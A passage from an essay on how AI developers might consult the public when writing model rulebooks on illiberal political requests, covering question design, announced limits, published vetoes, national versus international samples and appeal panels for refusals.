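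A model that learns its politics from the text available in a language is not following any particular public. A majoritarian might not object to a model that is more favorable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin, provided that Mandarin speakers are too. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest other explanations for the difference, such as text that follows a government's line or effects of translation. Where a government censors the press, published text is a poor record of what people think. A Mandarin speaker in Taiwan, a liberal democracy, would also get the same answers as one in Beijing.

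Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, but the results still suggest that tests of how a model treats illiberal government should use the language its users speak and the tasks they give it.

### Choosing the questions

Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish rulebooks for their models, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. A developer that wants the public's help with its rulebook must first decide what to ask.

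People can rank answers, as participants did for OpenAI, without knowing what "objectivity" means. Ranking also avoids relying on the word "democracy", which people in much of Latin America may support while disagreeing about whether the president must obey the courts. But someone else has to infer a rule from the rankings, which OpenAI admits is not an exact science. Participants who dislike an answer that helps a president close a newspaper may object to the closure, the president or the answer's tone. A vote on a written rule leaves less to infer. A developer could combine the two methods by drafting a rule from the rankings and then asking the same people whether it matches what they meant.

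Whether to put authoritarian options to a vote at all is a harder question. Goodin objects that a vote on whether AI should help silence a minority already treats that minority with disrespect, whatever the result. People may also feel cheated if a company asks for their opinion and then ignores it. But leaving these questions out hides the disagreement and may deprive the developer of public support it could cite. If 70 per cent of a country opposed letting AI help abolish elections, for example, the developer could show that its refusal to help had democratic support. A developer should ask only if it would also publish an unwelcome result.

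Even an open process depends on which submissions its organisers accept. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, removed irrelevant statements. A developer could let supporters and opponents of the president each add a fixed number of questions. Both sides' concerns would then be on the ballot, but the concerns of people on neither side might be left out.

### Announcing limits and explaining vetoes

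If a developer tells participants from the start that no vote can make a model help abolish elections, nobody can accuse it of inventing the limit after losing. The developer also cannot add a new limit when it sees a result it dislikes. OpenAI's statement that changes high in the Spec are less likely to succeed is much vaguer, and people cannot tell from it which proposals are hopeless.

However, announcing limits may change who takes part. Suppose a third of the 60 per cent who want an unchecked leader drop out when they read the list. The two sides would then be equal, and the country would look more liberal than it is. A developer could detect this by telling a random half of the people it invites about the limits beforehand and comparing the two groups. The other half would still have to learn of the limits before any vote that counted.

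A developer cannot foresee every harmful proposal, so it may need to refuse one that its announced list of limits does not cover, such as a new method of political targeting. One solution is to let the developer veto such a proposal once, explain why, and add the limit to the list before the next vote. But a developer worried about surprises will be tempted to announce a very long list, which could leave the public little to vote on except tone and formatting.

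Publishing vetoes is useful because it lets outsiders check whether a developer applies its reasons consistently. If a developer refuses to write tailored political messages for ordinary users because targeting is dangerous, but sells the same service to a ruling party, the stated reason looks false. OpenAI did well to publish its data along with its decisions. It would have been more useful to also give the level of support for each proposal it turned down. For tailored political content, it said that "many participants" were in favour, as quoted by OwnYourAI.

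If a developer publishes its reasons for refusing a proposal, the explanation of why the proposal is dangerous may show people how to cause the harm. A president could also use the refusal to tell voters that a foreign company had overruled 60 per cent of them. That might make the company's other limits less popular, but a secret veto would be worse if it leaked. Published reasons can also be incomplete, since staff may drop or reword a proposal before it reaches a formal decision. A public log that began with the first draft would fix some of this, but it would make staff more cautious about what they write down. Deferred proposals should have a date for a decision, so that a developer can't refuse something indefinitely without having to defend the refusal.

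### Whose public, and who hears an appeal

OpenAI consulted one international group. This suits a product with a single set of defaults, and it prevents the majority in any one country from removing protections that the opposition there relies on. But a developer learns very little about each country this way. If a third of 1,000 participants live in the United States, the other 18 countries average about 37 each. A random sample of 37 people has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so a developer could not distinguish a country where 60 per cent want an unchecked leader from one that is evenly divided.

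Requiring participants to read English makes the sample even less representative in countries where mostly richer and better-educated people can. If poorer people there are more open to a strong leader, as Pew found in Britain, such an exercise will underestimate how common illiberal views are.

Consulting each country separately would answer the complaint that a foreign company is imposing its values, and larger national samples would show what people there want. But separate consultations would also give the 60 per cent control over the model that the other 40 per cent use. Participants may also not answer freely where the police can arrest people without a court order. A compromise would let each public choose its own defaults, such as how a model describes the political parties, while the limits stayed the same everywhere. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults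 that reflect different values. Someone would still have to decide whether a model's refusal to criticise the president was a default or a breach of the limits.

Even a well-chosen limit will sometimes produce a wrong refusal, so people need a way to challenge refusals. OpenAI compares its Spec to a written constitution that needs something like case law to settle hard cases. In a liberal democracy, different people write the law and apply it as judges, but OpenAI's staff do both. An outside panel that could overturn refusals would separate the two roles and partly provide the right of challenge that Kazeev and Phan want.

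Choosing the panel is difficult. A national court is the obvious choice in a country with independent judges, but a bad one where the president appoints them all. If the company picks the panel, the president's supporters will feel that the company is still deciding. A jury of randomly chosen citizens would have a better claim to speak for the public, but in the divided country most of its members would usually support the president. If the jury could abolish any limit it reviewed, that majority would remove each limit the first time someone appealed against it.

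This is a reason to distinguish appeals about how a limit applies from appeals against the limit itself. After hearing who would appoint the members of a new electoral commission, a jury could decide whether the commission is a real reform or a way of ending free elections. Removing the limit could require agreement across groups, or one vote before a change of government and another after it. The president's supporters will rightly say that this still denies the majority what it wants, but they would at least know how to change the rule.

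Appeals also take time. An aide whose request concerns next week's election cannot wait a month for a ruling, and neither can an opposition party that needs help to contest its disqualification. If the requested help might have irreversible effects, a developer could let the refusal stand until the panel rules, and otherwise let the model go ahead. Dissidents are the least likely to appeal, because an appeal could identify them to the police. To hear from them, a panel would have to accept anonymous cases or let organisations abroad bring cases on their behalf.
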